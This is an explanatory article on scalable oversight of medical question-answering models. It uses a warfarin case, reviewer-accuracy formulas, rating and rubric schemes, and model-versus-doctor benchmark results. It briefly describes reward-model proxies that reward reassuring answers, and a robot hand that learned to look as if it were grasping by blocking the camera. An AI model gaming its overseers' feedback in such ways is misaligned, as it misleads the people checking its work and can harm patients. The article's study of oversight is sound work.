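# Scalable oversight of medical question answering when models match or exceed doctors

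## What it means to oversee a medical model that answers as well as doctors

More than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT alone, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The large language models behind such chatbots get most of their medical knowledge by learning to predict the next word in vast amounts of text from books, papers and web pages. Prediction alone does not make a model a good adviser, because that text includes quack remedies and outdated textbooks. Developers therefore train the models further on human feedback, meaning ratings, preferences, corrections or written criteria, which in medicine come mostly from clinicians.

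The method depends on clinicians being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. That is no longer a safe assumption once a model answers about as well as they do. Scalable oversight is supervision that stays reliable when the model is as capable as its supervisors or more so.

### How doctors' judgement gets into a model

In an invented case, a 62-year-old man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, writes that his dentist has prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole for a gum abscess, and asks whether he can take both. Metronidazole slows the breakdown of warfarin, so the combination can cause serious bleeding. A good answer includes this risk, advice to call the dentist or his warfarin clinic before the first dose, and the signs of bleeding that need emergency care.

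The simplest way to teach a model this is for doctors to write good answers and developers to train the model to reproduce them. Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models*, trained Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2 on exam questions and consumer health questions with their answers. Training on examples has limits, though. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, tuned a small model on 9,000 example answers that a stronger model had written to fit doctors' criteria. The small model's score rose on the questions it had trained on but showed no lasting gain on new ones.

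Judging an answer also takes less work than writing one. So the model produces two answers to the warfarin question, one with the warning and one saying that a short course of antibiotics is usually fine, and a doctor picks the better one. The recorded choice is a preference label. Lyu and colleagues collected such labels for 7,034 medical questions that people had put to chatbots. Three physicians judged each pair and the majority decided; all three agreed on 55.2% of pairs. Some developers reserve doctors for the hard cases. *MedXIAOHE* (2026) describes a pipeline in which medically trained annotators check and rank answers mainly where several models disagree. This saves labour but could let through a mistake that all the models share.

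The labels then go into a reward model, a second model whose job is to score answers as the doctors would. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the procedure as a loop of collecting feedback, fitting the reward model and optimising the original model against it. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a doctor prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

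$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a rater prefers either one, and a lead of two points raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 88%. Fitting adjusts the scores until these predictions match the labels as closely as possible. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the answering model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. No doctor needs to read the answers at this stage. The score reflects what doctors approved of, which is only a proxy for what was good for the patient. If busy raters tended to pick the short, reassuring answer about antibiotics, the reward model will score reassurance highly and the answering model will give more of it.

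A preference label also leaves out the reason for the choice. A rubric sets out the reasons as a list of criteria with points. For the warfarin question, it might give five points for naming the bleeding risk, five for telling the man to ring before the first dose and three for the warning signs, and take away five for telling him to stop warfarin on his own. An answer that gives the risk and the warning signs but doesn't tell him to ring earns 8 of 13 points. Lyu and colleagues had a language model draft 7 to 20 criteria per question. One physician corrected the draft and a second audited it, and three-quarters of the rubrics passed on the first round. Doctors cannot mark every answer, so the rubric is often applied by a model grader, a language model that marks in place of a person. Its marks can also serve as a reward in training. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering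 in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), a judge model gives a yes or no on each criterion and a formula turns the verdicts into one number.

Before release, developers test the new model on realistic health conversations, which graders score against rubrics written by physicians, and physicians try the product themselves. OpenAI reports doing both for its health features. The doctors' judgement decides whether the model is good enough to release, and often the same kind of judgement shaped the model. If the doctors who wrote the training rubric and those who wrote the test both forgot the phone call before the first dose, the model will neither learn to mention it nor lose marks for leaving it out.

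### The health-advice question

The problem took its present form in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021), an essay by a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra observed that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, had more information about illnesses and remedies than the strangers people might ask on Reddit or Facebook, but by default it wrote like a random internet user. Cotra asked how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get "the best health advice it can give", and how they could tell whether they had got it.

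In the board game Go, a program can learn to play moves that the best human players would not recognise as good, because the result of the game supplies the training signal. Cotra contrasted this with "fuzzy tasks", which have no adequate automatic signal. Health advice is one such task, so developers fall back on human judgement, even though the model may have surpassed it.

Cotra proposed studying this through sandwiching, in which people who know less than the model try to get reliable answers out of it and people who know more check the result. The less expert group might be helped by models that explain technical terms, or by decomposition, which splits a problem into parts that people can check separately. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) kept both the design and the medical example. Bowman and colleagues asked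 whether a group of non-clinicians could get a model to give only appropriate medical advice without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. The model would have memorised more research than any one doctor has read, along with plenty that is dated or debunked. They credited the idea of scalable oversight to a 2016 paper by Amodei and others, and defined it as reliable supervision that remains effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. They listed debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a less expert judge, as a candidate method, and ran a simpler first experiment with multiple-choice questions.

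Sandwiching needs people who are better than the model and can judge who was right. For GPT-3 and health advice, doctors could fill that role. The group who could do so was already smaller for Med-PaLM 2, a 2023 model. In a small pilot, specialists preferred its answers to those of generalist physicians, while generalists rated the two about equally. Singhal and colleagues concluded that highly specialised raters and work on scalable oversight would be crucial as models approached physicians' level.

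Expert-level performance always means performing as well as particular clinicians on a particular task, and by late 2026 models often did better than the clinicians they were compared with. In September, an OpenEvidence model achieved the first perfect score on MedQA, a benchmark of US licensing-exam questions, according to *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026). In October, Microsoft presented a system more than twice as accurate as generalist physicians on complex diagnoses, according to *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026). But all seven systems in *ClinEdge* (2026) did poorly on real patient cases that experienced clinicians had picked to defeat pattern matching.

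### Too few hours, too few specialists, too little reliability

People who say that human feedback "does not scale" in medicine may mean different things, and definitions of scalable oversight also differ. Casper and colleagues describe it as effective supervision with limited resources and bandwidth, which mostly concerns supervisors' time. Bowman and colleagues had in mind supervisors whom the model has surpassed. Medicine adds another difficulty, since even an excellent doctor may not practice in the specialty a question requires.

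The shortage of reviewers' time is the easiest problem to see. The evaluation in *CLExEval* (2026) took four medically trained people an estimated 1,000 hours and covered only two models and 40 source cases. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians working with the company had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses by June 2026. ChatGPT handles billions of health messages a week, so those responses equal less than 0.1% of one week's traffic.

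Paying physicians and using model graders both relieve this shortage. Lyu and colleagues' labels and rubrics cost about 15,000 dollars and took 111 physicians 632 hours, or a little over five minutes per question. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) trained a grader to imitate physicians' marks, using between 2 and 46 scored cases per task. But such a grader applies the physicians' judgement, including its faults, to many more answers. Buckley and colleagues suspect that their grader gave one generous mark because the physicians it learned from were lenient.

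More hours of review do not help if the doctors lack the relevant expertise. Suppose both answers to the warfarin question give the warning, and one adds that the man should cut his warfarin dose by a third in advance. Most physicians can confirm the warning, but far fewer manage warfarin often enough to judge the dose cut, and rereading the answer will not help the rest. OpenAI's network of more than 260 physicians covers 26 specialties, an average of about ten physicians in each, spread over 60 countries. Sending each question to the right specialist would provide the expertise but worsen the shortage of hours, because specialists' hours are the scarcest. Buckley and colleagues list as open questions whether the human standard should be average or expert physicians, and generalists or subspecialists.

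Even the right specialist with enough time can judge answers unreliably. Casper and colleagues distinguish mistakes caused by haste or inattention, which better working conditions can reduce, from mistakes on tasks that people judge badly even with full information and plenty of time. They class the second kind as a fundamental limit of the method. In one experiment they cite, people checking a model's summaries with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's advice when the evidence or their own judgement should have led them to reject it, can make doctors even less reliable.

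How reliable a supervisor needs to be also depends on how accurate the model is. A doctor who judges 90% of answers correctly can supervise a model that is right 60% of the time, but may not be reliable enough to supervise one that is right 95% of the time. Hiring ten more equally skilled doctors adds reviewing time, but it improves reliability only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

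### What can count as the right answer

To measure how reliable a doctor is, researchers need to compare the doctor's answers with ground truth, the answers they treat as correct. Medicine has several sources of ground truth.

A confirmed diagnosis, from a biopsy for instance, is about as firm as ground truth gets, but people can still disagree about how to mark answers against it. When Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 no more than the first 40 words or so of published hospital cases, the right diagnosis was in its list of ten for 42% of cases and at the top for 12%, with the same ground truth used for both counts.

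Patient outcomes are a good test of predictions. The American College of Surgeons' surgical risk calculator draws on the records of 1,414,006 patients. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) points out that hospitals had recorded who died or had complications, so researchers could check every prediction. Advice is harder to score this way, because the man on warfarin may take both drugs on bad advice and come to no harm, or follow good advice and bleed anyway. His outcome alone is weak evidence about the quality of the answer he got, so judging advice by outcomes takes many patients and a fair comparison group.

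A clinical guideline provides a written standard that can stand in for some specialist knowledge. For *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026), an orthopaedic surgeon and a cardiac surgeon checked 300 model answers spanning 169 guideline histories. They could compare each answer with the verified current recommendation instead of relying on memory. But guidelines change, and the same paper sorts the revisions into twelve types, including replaced recommendations, withdrawn recommendations and new thresholds. Any of these can make a previously correct answer wrong. The cancer benchmark in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) is designed so that researchers can regenerate it whenever a new edition of the guideline comes out.

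When no test, record or guideline can settle the correct answer, researchers can ask a panel of experts. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Its developers checked it against the majority verdict of at least seven ophthalmologists, which was expensive but gave each image one agreed answer.

A patient's question often has no such answer, because no single paragraph is the correct reply. Parts of the reply may be checkable, such as whether it warns the man about bleeding, and a doctor who marks that wrongly has made a mistake. But competent clinicians can disagree, without anyone being wrong, about whether the reply is complete enough and whether to cut the dose in advance or keep it and test his blood early. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend resolving disagreements about plain facts and recording the defensible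 ones.

For open-ended text of this sort, they write, the ground truth is clinical review, in which clinicians judge the output against the evidence. That works well while the clinicians know more than the model. When they don't, a model that disagrees with the clinicians because they are mistaken gets the same mark as a model that is wrong.

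## When a doctor's correction improves an answer and when it makes it worse

Suppose a model answers yes/no medical questions correctly 95% of the time and a doctor answers them correctly 85% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the doctor is no more likely to slip on the questions the model gets wrong than on any others. These accuracies are illustrations, not measurements. Over 10,000 questions they would give these counts:

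| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 8,075 | 1,425 |
| Model wrong | 425 | 75 |

The doctor and the model disagree on 1,850 questions, or 18.5%, and the model is right in about 77% of those. Replacing the model's answer with the doctor's at every disagreement fixes 425 errors but introduces 1,425 new ones, so accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. If developers train the model on the doctor's corrections, they train it on a wrong answer roughly three times in four.

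This result hardly depends on whether the model and the doctor err independently. The model would still be right in 75% of disagreements if they never erred on the same question, and in all of them if the doctor missed everything the model missed. The doctor's opinion is informative, because an answer that both give is right 99% of the time. Answers get worse because the doctor, who is less accurate than the model, has the final say in every disagreement.

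### Errors repaired and right answers overruled

In practice a reviewer usually reads the model's answer first and lets most of it stand. Two rates then matter. Call *f* the share of the model's wrong answers that the reviewer puts right, and *h* the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly overrules. If the model's accuracy is *a*, review changes accuracy by

$$\Delta = (1-a)f - ah$$

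Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, uses this identity for language models that revise their own answers, and the algebra is the same for a doctor. Review helps only when *h* is below *f*(1 − *a*)/*a*. For an imaginary reviewer who repairs 60% of errors, the limit tightens quickly as the model improves:

| Model's accuracy | Errors per 1,000 answers | Errors repaired | Right answers the reviewer can overrule before review does harm |
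|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 240 | 240 of 600 (40%) |
| 80% | 200 | 120 | 120 of 800 (15%) |
| 95% | 50 | 30 | 30 of 950 (3.2%) |
| 99% | 10 | 6 | 6 of 990 (0.6%) |

Only trials can show whether real doctors stay under limits like these.

In Zhang's measurements on models, the effect of reconsidering answers depended heavily on starting accuracy. When Meta's Llama-3.1-70B reconsidered its answers to yes/no reading questions, it corrected 122 errors but overturned 159 right answers, so its accuracy fell about a point from 89%. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, tested on school arithmetic, corrected the same share of its errors as the larger model (35%) and overturned a larger share of its right answers (19% against 5%). It still gained 25 points because it had started at 17%. Zhang also varied the instruction to reconsider, and more forceful wording added more harmful changes than helpful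 ones. This is a reason to doubt that telling reviewers to be stricter would help.

Repeating a review that lowers accuracy doesn't undo the loss. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* that if the share of errors repaired (*f*) and the share of right answers overruled (*h*) stay constant from round to round, accuracy converges on *f*/(*f* + *h*), wherever it began. A chain of reviewers who each repair 60% of errors and overrule 5% of right answers would therefore lower a model's accuracy from 99% towards 92%.

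The repair rate may also fall below 60%. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on human supervision of AI output, points out that inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, and errors become rare as models improve. If the reviewer of the 99% accurate model caught only 30% of its errors, the limit on wrongly overruled answers would halve to 0.3%.

Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, though some harm patients far more than others. A reviewer can lower accuracy and still help patients if the repaired errors are missed serious bleeds and the needless corrections only lead to extra phone calls. Suppose repairing one error does as much good as ten needless corrections do harm. The limit for the 95% accurate model then rises from 3.2% to about 32%. This is probably the best case for a cautious reviewer, but it holds only if the needless corrections do little harm, which isn't true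 of telling a patient to stop a drug he needs.

### How many preference labels it takes

A preference label has no answer to overwrite, so a mistaken one does its harm by diluting the good ones. Count each vote for the better answer as +1 and each vote for the worse one as −1. If every rater is right with probability *q*, then *n* raters produce an expected lead of *n*(2*q* − 1), while chance scatters the total by roughly √*n*. The lead stands clear of the scatter once *n* is large enough, and the number needed grows as

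$$n \propto \frac{1}{(2q-1)^2}$$

At *q* = 75% the right-hand side is 4, and at 55% it is 100, so the less reliable raters have to supply 25 times as many labels. The rule is approximate. A majority vote needs nine raters at 75% to be right 95% of the time, and about 270 at 55%, which is about 30 times as many. A panel of three, the size Lyu and colleagues used, would pick the better answer 84% of the time with raters at 75% and 57% of the time with raters at 55%. These reliabilities are again illustrations, but *q* probably does fall as models improve, because two good answers differ in finer points than a good one and a bad one.

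Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, proved a more general version for paid online workers, in which the average of (2*q* − 1)² across the workers determines how many labels are needed. Because the terms are squared, uneven expertise reduces that number. If half the raters always know the answer and half toss a coin, their average accuracy is 75%. They need only half as many labels as a group in which everyone is right 75% of the time, provided the pattern of answers can be used to identify the reliable raters. For medicine, this favours finding the few specialists who know the answer over hiring more generalists with partial knowledge.

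Karger and colleagues assume that raters are right more often than not. They suggest defending this assumption by defining the truth as whatever most of the crowd would say. That may work for deciding whether a picture is suitable for children, but it fails when the question is whether the model's answers are better than the crowd's. If most doctors prefer the worse answer, each extra label makes the wrong verdict more secure.

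### Mistakes that raters share

The label count also assumes that raters err independently. Doctors learn from the same textbooks and guidelines, so a recommendation that changed last year could catch many of them out together. If the errors of any two raters correlate at *r*, a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish gives the number of independent raters that *n* raters are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

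With an illustrative correlation of 0.2, three raters are worth 2.1 independent votes, ten are worth 3.6 and a hundred are worth 4.8. The total can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 5 here. Even a correlation of 0.01 caps the panel at 100 independent votes, fewer than the roughly 270 needed when raters are right 55% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven developers, which judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Had their errors been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Ten labels from the datasets' human annotators were equivalent to more independent labels, between 4.0 and 5.8, though Kohli had to treat the annotators as interchangeable. The study didn't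 measure doctors, but it shows why even high agreement within a panel can't by itself establish that the panel is right.

Errors of this kind can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a doctor answers 85 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. Model A gets those 85 and five others right, and model B gets those 85 and ten others right. If the doctor's answers serve as the answer key, A scores 95 because it shares ten of the doctor's mistakes, while B shares only five and scores 90. A perfect model would score 85. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that this reversal occurs on questions with two possible answers whenever the models are right everywhere the grader is right.

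The usual remedy is to collect some true labels and use them to correct the grader's marks statistically. Dorner and colleagues proved that when the grader is no more accurate than the model, this remedy can at best halve the number of true labels needed. They were mainly concerned with model graders, but the proof also covers human raters who are less than expert.

### Checking can be easier than answering

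A reviewer may be able to spot a bad answer without knowing the right one, because checking means judging a single answer rather than searching a huge space of possible ones. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, found that models judged the steps of their own solutions correctly more often than they produced correct steps. If the same holds for doctors, *f* can be high and *h* low even when the doctor would have given a worse answer than the model.

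This reply doesn't work for a bare yes/no question, because judging whether "yes" is right requires answering the question. The answer needs content that the doctor can test. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe tasks where a wrong answer can be refuted with a short piece of evidence, such as a counterexample or a contradiction, which a person can confirm without following the whole argument. For example, if an answer says that metronidazole is safe for the man on warfarin, one entry in a drug-interaction reference refutes it. Marro and colleagues stress that such evidence can show an answer is wrong, but passing the check doesn't show that an answer is right.

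Much medical advice leaves no such sign. When an answer omits something, the doctor has no line to look up, and no single reference entry settles whether this man should cut his dose in advance. According to *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), the checker in fields without exact checks can judge quality only approximately, so using it to select answers raises their expected quality but doesn't guarantee a correct one.

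Checking an answer can also be harder than writing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) notes that when a question has many right answers, producing one of them can be easier than separating borderline right answers from borderline wrong ones. For example, a doctor who could not judge the warfarin dose cut could still write the man a safe reply.

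Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out what someone would have to know before trusting such a review. Each check needs a known limit on how often a false claim can pass it, and another on how often the person carries it out wrongly. In their example, which assumes certain rates of human error, a person verifies a matrix calculation either by redoing it or by running five small random tests. Redoing it lets a false result through up to 6.2% of the time, compared with up to 3.3% for the tests. But a true result is guaranteed to pass the tests at least 91% of the time, compared with at least 94% for redoing the calculation. The tests met both of their targets, and redoing the calculation did too when they halved its assumed difficulty. The limit on how often a false claim can pass is known mathematically for these checks, but it is hard to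 see how anyone could establish one for checking a paragraph of health advice.

### Doctors and models may fail on different questions

In the opening example, the doctor was right on 425 of the 500 questions that the model got wrong. Anyone who could tell which 425 these were could raise accuracy from 95% to 99.25% by using the doctor's answers on them, so a doctor who is less accurate than the model can still be valuable. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) argue in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that doctors and models make mistakes for different reasons. For example, a doctor may be tired, while a model may invent a reference. They cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases, which found that doctors' errors differed from models' errors more than models' errors differed from one another's.

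A doctor and a model can reason differently and still get the same hard cases wrong, so Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to count shared errors before adopting a model. In their worked example, the clinician errs on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong on 1.5%, about twice as many.

Even when a doctor and a model make different errors, someone has to decide whom to believe. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) considered judges whose stated probabilities are accurate on average, so that 80% of the cases they call 80% likely turn out positive. They proved that any fixed rule for combining those probabilities into a yes-or-no answer will sometimes do worse than the least accurate judge, unless it practically always follows the same judge. This applies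 to averaging the probabilities and to trusting whoever is more confident. The only safe exception is to let a judge overrule when that judge is certain, which in the theorem means never wrong in such cases. To avoid doing worse than the least accurate judge, any other rule needs the judges' errors to be independent, or data on how they err together.

Amoei and colleagues propose sending disagreements to a second clinician who judges independently. In the opening example, a second doctor who is also right 85% of the time would raise accuracy to 96.5% if the two doctors' errors were uncorrelated. The gain over the model alone disappears at a correlation of about 0.13, and at 0.2 accuracy is 94.2%, lower than the model's.

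Another approach is to ask people only about questions where the model is weak. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a fact-checking experiment that gave human raters the items on which the model was least confident, and the raters were more accurate than the model on those items. For this to work in medicine, the model would have to be less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, and doctors would have to stay accurate on the hard questions they were given.

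A doctor's and a model's answers can lose any independence they had once one sees the other's answer. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which the model included all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first. People are also influenced by a model's answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing the model's two leading answers raised people's accuracy by 17 points where the model was right but did not significantly raise it where the model was wrong.

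### The doctor may know something the model does not

The man on warfarin may look pale, or may have told his doctor last week that he had stopped taking the tablets. A model that has only his typed question can't use either fact, however much medical knowledge it has.

In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of knowledge in emergency departments, where physicians decide whether to admit patients with bleeding from the gut. They compared 2,893 patients using a standard risk score based on nine recorded facts. At most values of the score, physicians' decisions helped to predict which of the patients with that score would come to harm. Yet an earlier paper on the same problem, *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), concluded that the score was as good as the physicians' own decisions and arguably better. The physicians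 therefore knew something useful that the score missed, even though they were no more accurate overall. To make use of this knowledge, Alur and colleagues sorted patients into seven groups that simple algorithms could not usefully divide further, and used the physician's judgement in the groups where it improved predictions.

A doctor's extra knowledge justifies a correction only if it is relevant to the answer, the doctor weighs it properly, and the model still lacks it. The doctor loses this advantage if someone can type the fact into the chat. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, missing facts cause 60% of its errors, and the doctor overrules it only when they know one of those facts. The doctor then corrects 60% of the errors and overrules almost no right answers, so accuracy rises to 98%. If the doctor also overrules 5% of the right answers on a hunch, accuracy falls to about 93%,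 which is lower than the model's accuracy without the doctor.

This defence applies to the doctor who is treating the patient. It applies much less to the physicians who produce most training feedback, because they usually read the same text as the model and have never met the person who wrote it. Casper and colleagues list this kind of missing information among the reasons human feedback goes wrong. They describe a robot hand trained by people who watched flat images of it. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it was reaching for the object.

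## Doctors' ratings of model answers and doctors' answers

The most direct way to compare a model with a doctor is to give both the same question and have other doctors choose between the answers without knowing who wrote which. Like the physicians who supply training feedback, these raters judge from text alone. Their choices are evidence about the quality of the models' answers and about how much developers can still learn from doctors' ratings. In a 2023 study that Singhal and colleagues cite, Ayers and others took 195 patient questions from a social media forum, and raters scored ChatGPT's answers above physicians' for both quality and empathy.

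### Med-PaLM 2 against physicians

Google announced Med-PaLM 2 in March 2023, so the results are old, but few later comparisons are as detailed. Singhal and colleagues had physicians write answers to consumer health questions. The physicians had no time limit, could use reference works, and knew they were writing for a layperson of average reading comprehension.

Raters first scored answers to 140 questions one at a time, and they rated the model's answers about as highly as the physicians'. The sample was too small to detect modest differences, so the researchers moved to side-by-side comparisons on 1,066 questions. The raters came from a pool of 15 physicians in the United States, Britain and India, who worked in general practice, internal medicine, cardiology, respiratory medicine, paediatrics and surgery. They saw each pair of answers in random order, without being told the source of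 either. Three had written some of the physicians' answers about two months earlier, but nobody rated their own.

For each pair, a rater answered nine questions, such as which answer better reflected medical consensus and which could cause more severe harm. Med-PaLM 2 did better than the physicians on eight of the nine. On medical consensus, raters preferred its answers 72.9% of the time. The exception was the question about which answer contained more material that it shouldn't, "either because it is inaccurate or irrelevant". This question combines two very different faults, so a model could lose on it by adding a harmless paragraph about dental hygiene or by getting a drug interaction wrong.

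Med-PaLM 2 also wrote longer answers, with a median of 794 characters on the 140-question set, against 337.5 for the physicians. If every sentence had a 2% chance of containing an error, whoever wrote it, a three-sentence answer would contain an error about 6% of the time and a seven-sentence one about 13% of the time. The longer answer would also have more room for what the patient needs to know. Length alone could therefore make the model look worse on unwanted content and better on omissions, which is what the raters reported. It explains the ratings on consensus and harm less easily, unless a fuller answer gives raters a better impression of everything else. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may have helped their model.

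The 72.9% preference also doesn't measure how much better the winning answers were. Raters could record a tie, but otherwise a win counted the same whether the answer had one more helpful sentence or the other answer was dangerous. Many of the margins may have been small, judging by the one-at-a-time ratings.

### Twenty questions from the bedside

The same researchers ran a pilot with harder questions, which specialists at Stanford had sent to a consultation service in 2017 and 2018 while caring for patients. Of the 100 questions in the service's files, 66 needed no information private to the hospital. Three clinicians with no access to Med-PaLM 2 picked 20 of these. Each question received three answers, one from a specialist in the relevant field, one from a generalist and one from Med-PaLM 2, which could search the web. One other specialist and 11 other generalists then ranked the three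 answers by usefulness, again without knowing who had written them.

| | Specialist raters | Generalist raters |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the model's answer to the generalist's | 65% | about 50% |
| Preferred the specialist's answer to the model's | about 60% | about 60% |

If the specialists were right, the model's answers were better than the generalists' in ways that generalist raters could not detect. If each generalist rater is right only half the time, eleven of them provide no more information than one. A developer who relied on their ratings would conclude that the model had only matched generalists when it had already surpassed them, and would have no signal for improving it further.

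However, in the other comparison, generalists preferred specialists' answers to the model's about as often as specialists did, so they could recognise some differences in quality. Perhaps a generalist reading another generalist's answer tends to miss whatever its author missed, while a specialist's answer contains things that a generalist can recognise as valuable when they read them. This would fit with doctors sharing mistakes, but the pilot can't confirm it.

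Twenty questions are too few to confirm much. Only one specialist rated each question, so 65% means 13 questions out of 20. A fair coin gives 13 or more heads in 20 tosses about 13% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 41% to 85%. If three specialists had chosen differently, the specialists would have been as evenly split as the generalists. The researchers would have needed about 85 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 65%. Having 11 generalists rate each question gives a better estimate of what generalists think, but only about the same 20 questions.

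Raters also judged whether each answer contained anything so incorrect that it could harm a patient. The specialist raters judged 17 of the model's 20 answers harmless, compared with 19 of the generalists' and 18 of the specialists', even though they found the model more useful than the generalists. When Singhal and colleagues required more than 80% of the generalist raters to agree that an answer was harmless, 16 of the model's answers passed, along with 17 of the generalists' and 15 of the specialists'. They saw no substantial difference in harm between the three sources, which seems right because the counts differed by only one or two answers. Still, usefulness and safety are separate judgements, and a developer who collects only ratings of usefulness may train a less safe model.

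### How a rubric score works

Later comparisons mostly replaced the bare preference with a rubric. In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 realistic health conversations for which physicians had written criteria. A model writes the next reply in each conversation and GPT-4.1, acting as model grader, decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The score compares the points earned with the maximum possible, as HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains:

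$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all the criteria the answer meets}}{\text{sum of the positive points available}}$$

Criteria for mistakes carry negative points, so a mistake lowers the top of the fraction and leaves the bottom alone. The invented rubric for the man on warfarin had 13 positive points, and three imaginary answers would score as follows:

| | Names the bleeding risk (+5) | Tells him to ring before the first dose (+5) | Lists the warning signs (+3) | Tells him to stop warfarin on his own (−5) | Score |
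|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor's two sentences | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10/13 = 77% |
| A model's full page | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 13/13 = 100% |
| The same page with bad advice about warfarin | 5 | 5 | 3 | −5 | 8/13 = 62% |

The rubric catches the bad advice about warfarin because its author anticipated it. If the full page also gave the wrong dose of metronidazole, it would still score 100%, since no criterion mentions that dose. An excellent point that the author didn't think of would earn no points. The score therefore measures how well an answer matches what some physicians expected, and a model gets no credit for knowing more than they do.

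*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubric criteria to mark 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. The median summary had 12 criteria. Of the 41,180 criteria, about 70% described content that an answer should include and 30% content to avoid. Answers therefore earn most of their points by including content, which is one reason long answers do well.

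Rubric designers also choose the weights. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) uses whole numbers from −10 to 10. *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, deducts five points for failing a safety criterion and one for failing a formatting criterion, so that a well-formatted but dangerous answer can't get a high score.

### Models that outscored doctors without edits

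OpenAI also had doctors reply to HealthBench conversations, both on their own and by editing a model's answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors' edits raised the scores of answers from September 2024 models, and that doctors writing alone scored lowest. By April 2025, two newer models, GPT-4.1 and o3, outscored the doctors without anyone editing their answers.

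This shift is to be expected, because a better model leaves fewer errors to repair and more good content to spoil. But o3 scored only 0.60, against 0.32 for GPT-4o in August 2024, which left 40% of the points for an editor to gain. A doctor who couldn't raise such a score would be overlooking things that other doctors had put in the rubric, or deleting things that those doctors wanted. Deleting them isn't necessarily a mistake, since a doctor might cut a paragraph because this patient doesn't need it, and lose the points attached to it.

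In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), it contains 525 cases in which a model must write the next reply in a conversation with a clinician. Graders mark the reply against a rubric that physicians wrote for that case. The cases cover consultations, documentation and medical research. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians* reports that, for comparison, OpenAI asked doctors to answer tasks in their own specialty with unlimited time and web access. This is a much stronger human standard than a generalist answering questions from any specialty.

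The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the doctors scored 43.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 when it ran inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version for medical professionals that searches peer-reviewed sources. Without this clinical workspace, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, so over two-thirds of its 15-point lead over the doctors came with the workspace. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) adds scores for general ChatGPT models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, which the company released that month.

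| Who answered | HealthBench Professional score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August 2026) | 44.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Doctors in their own specialty | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 38.4 |
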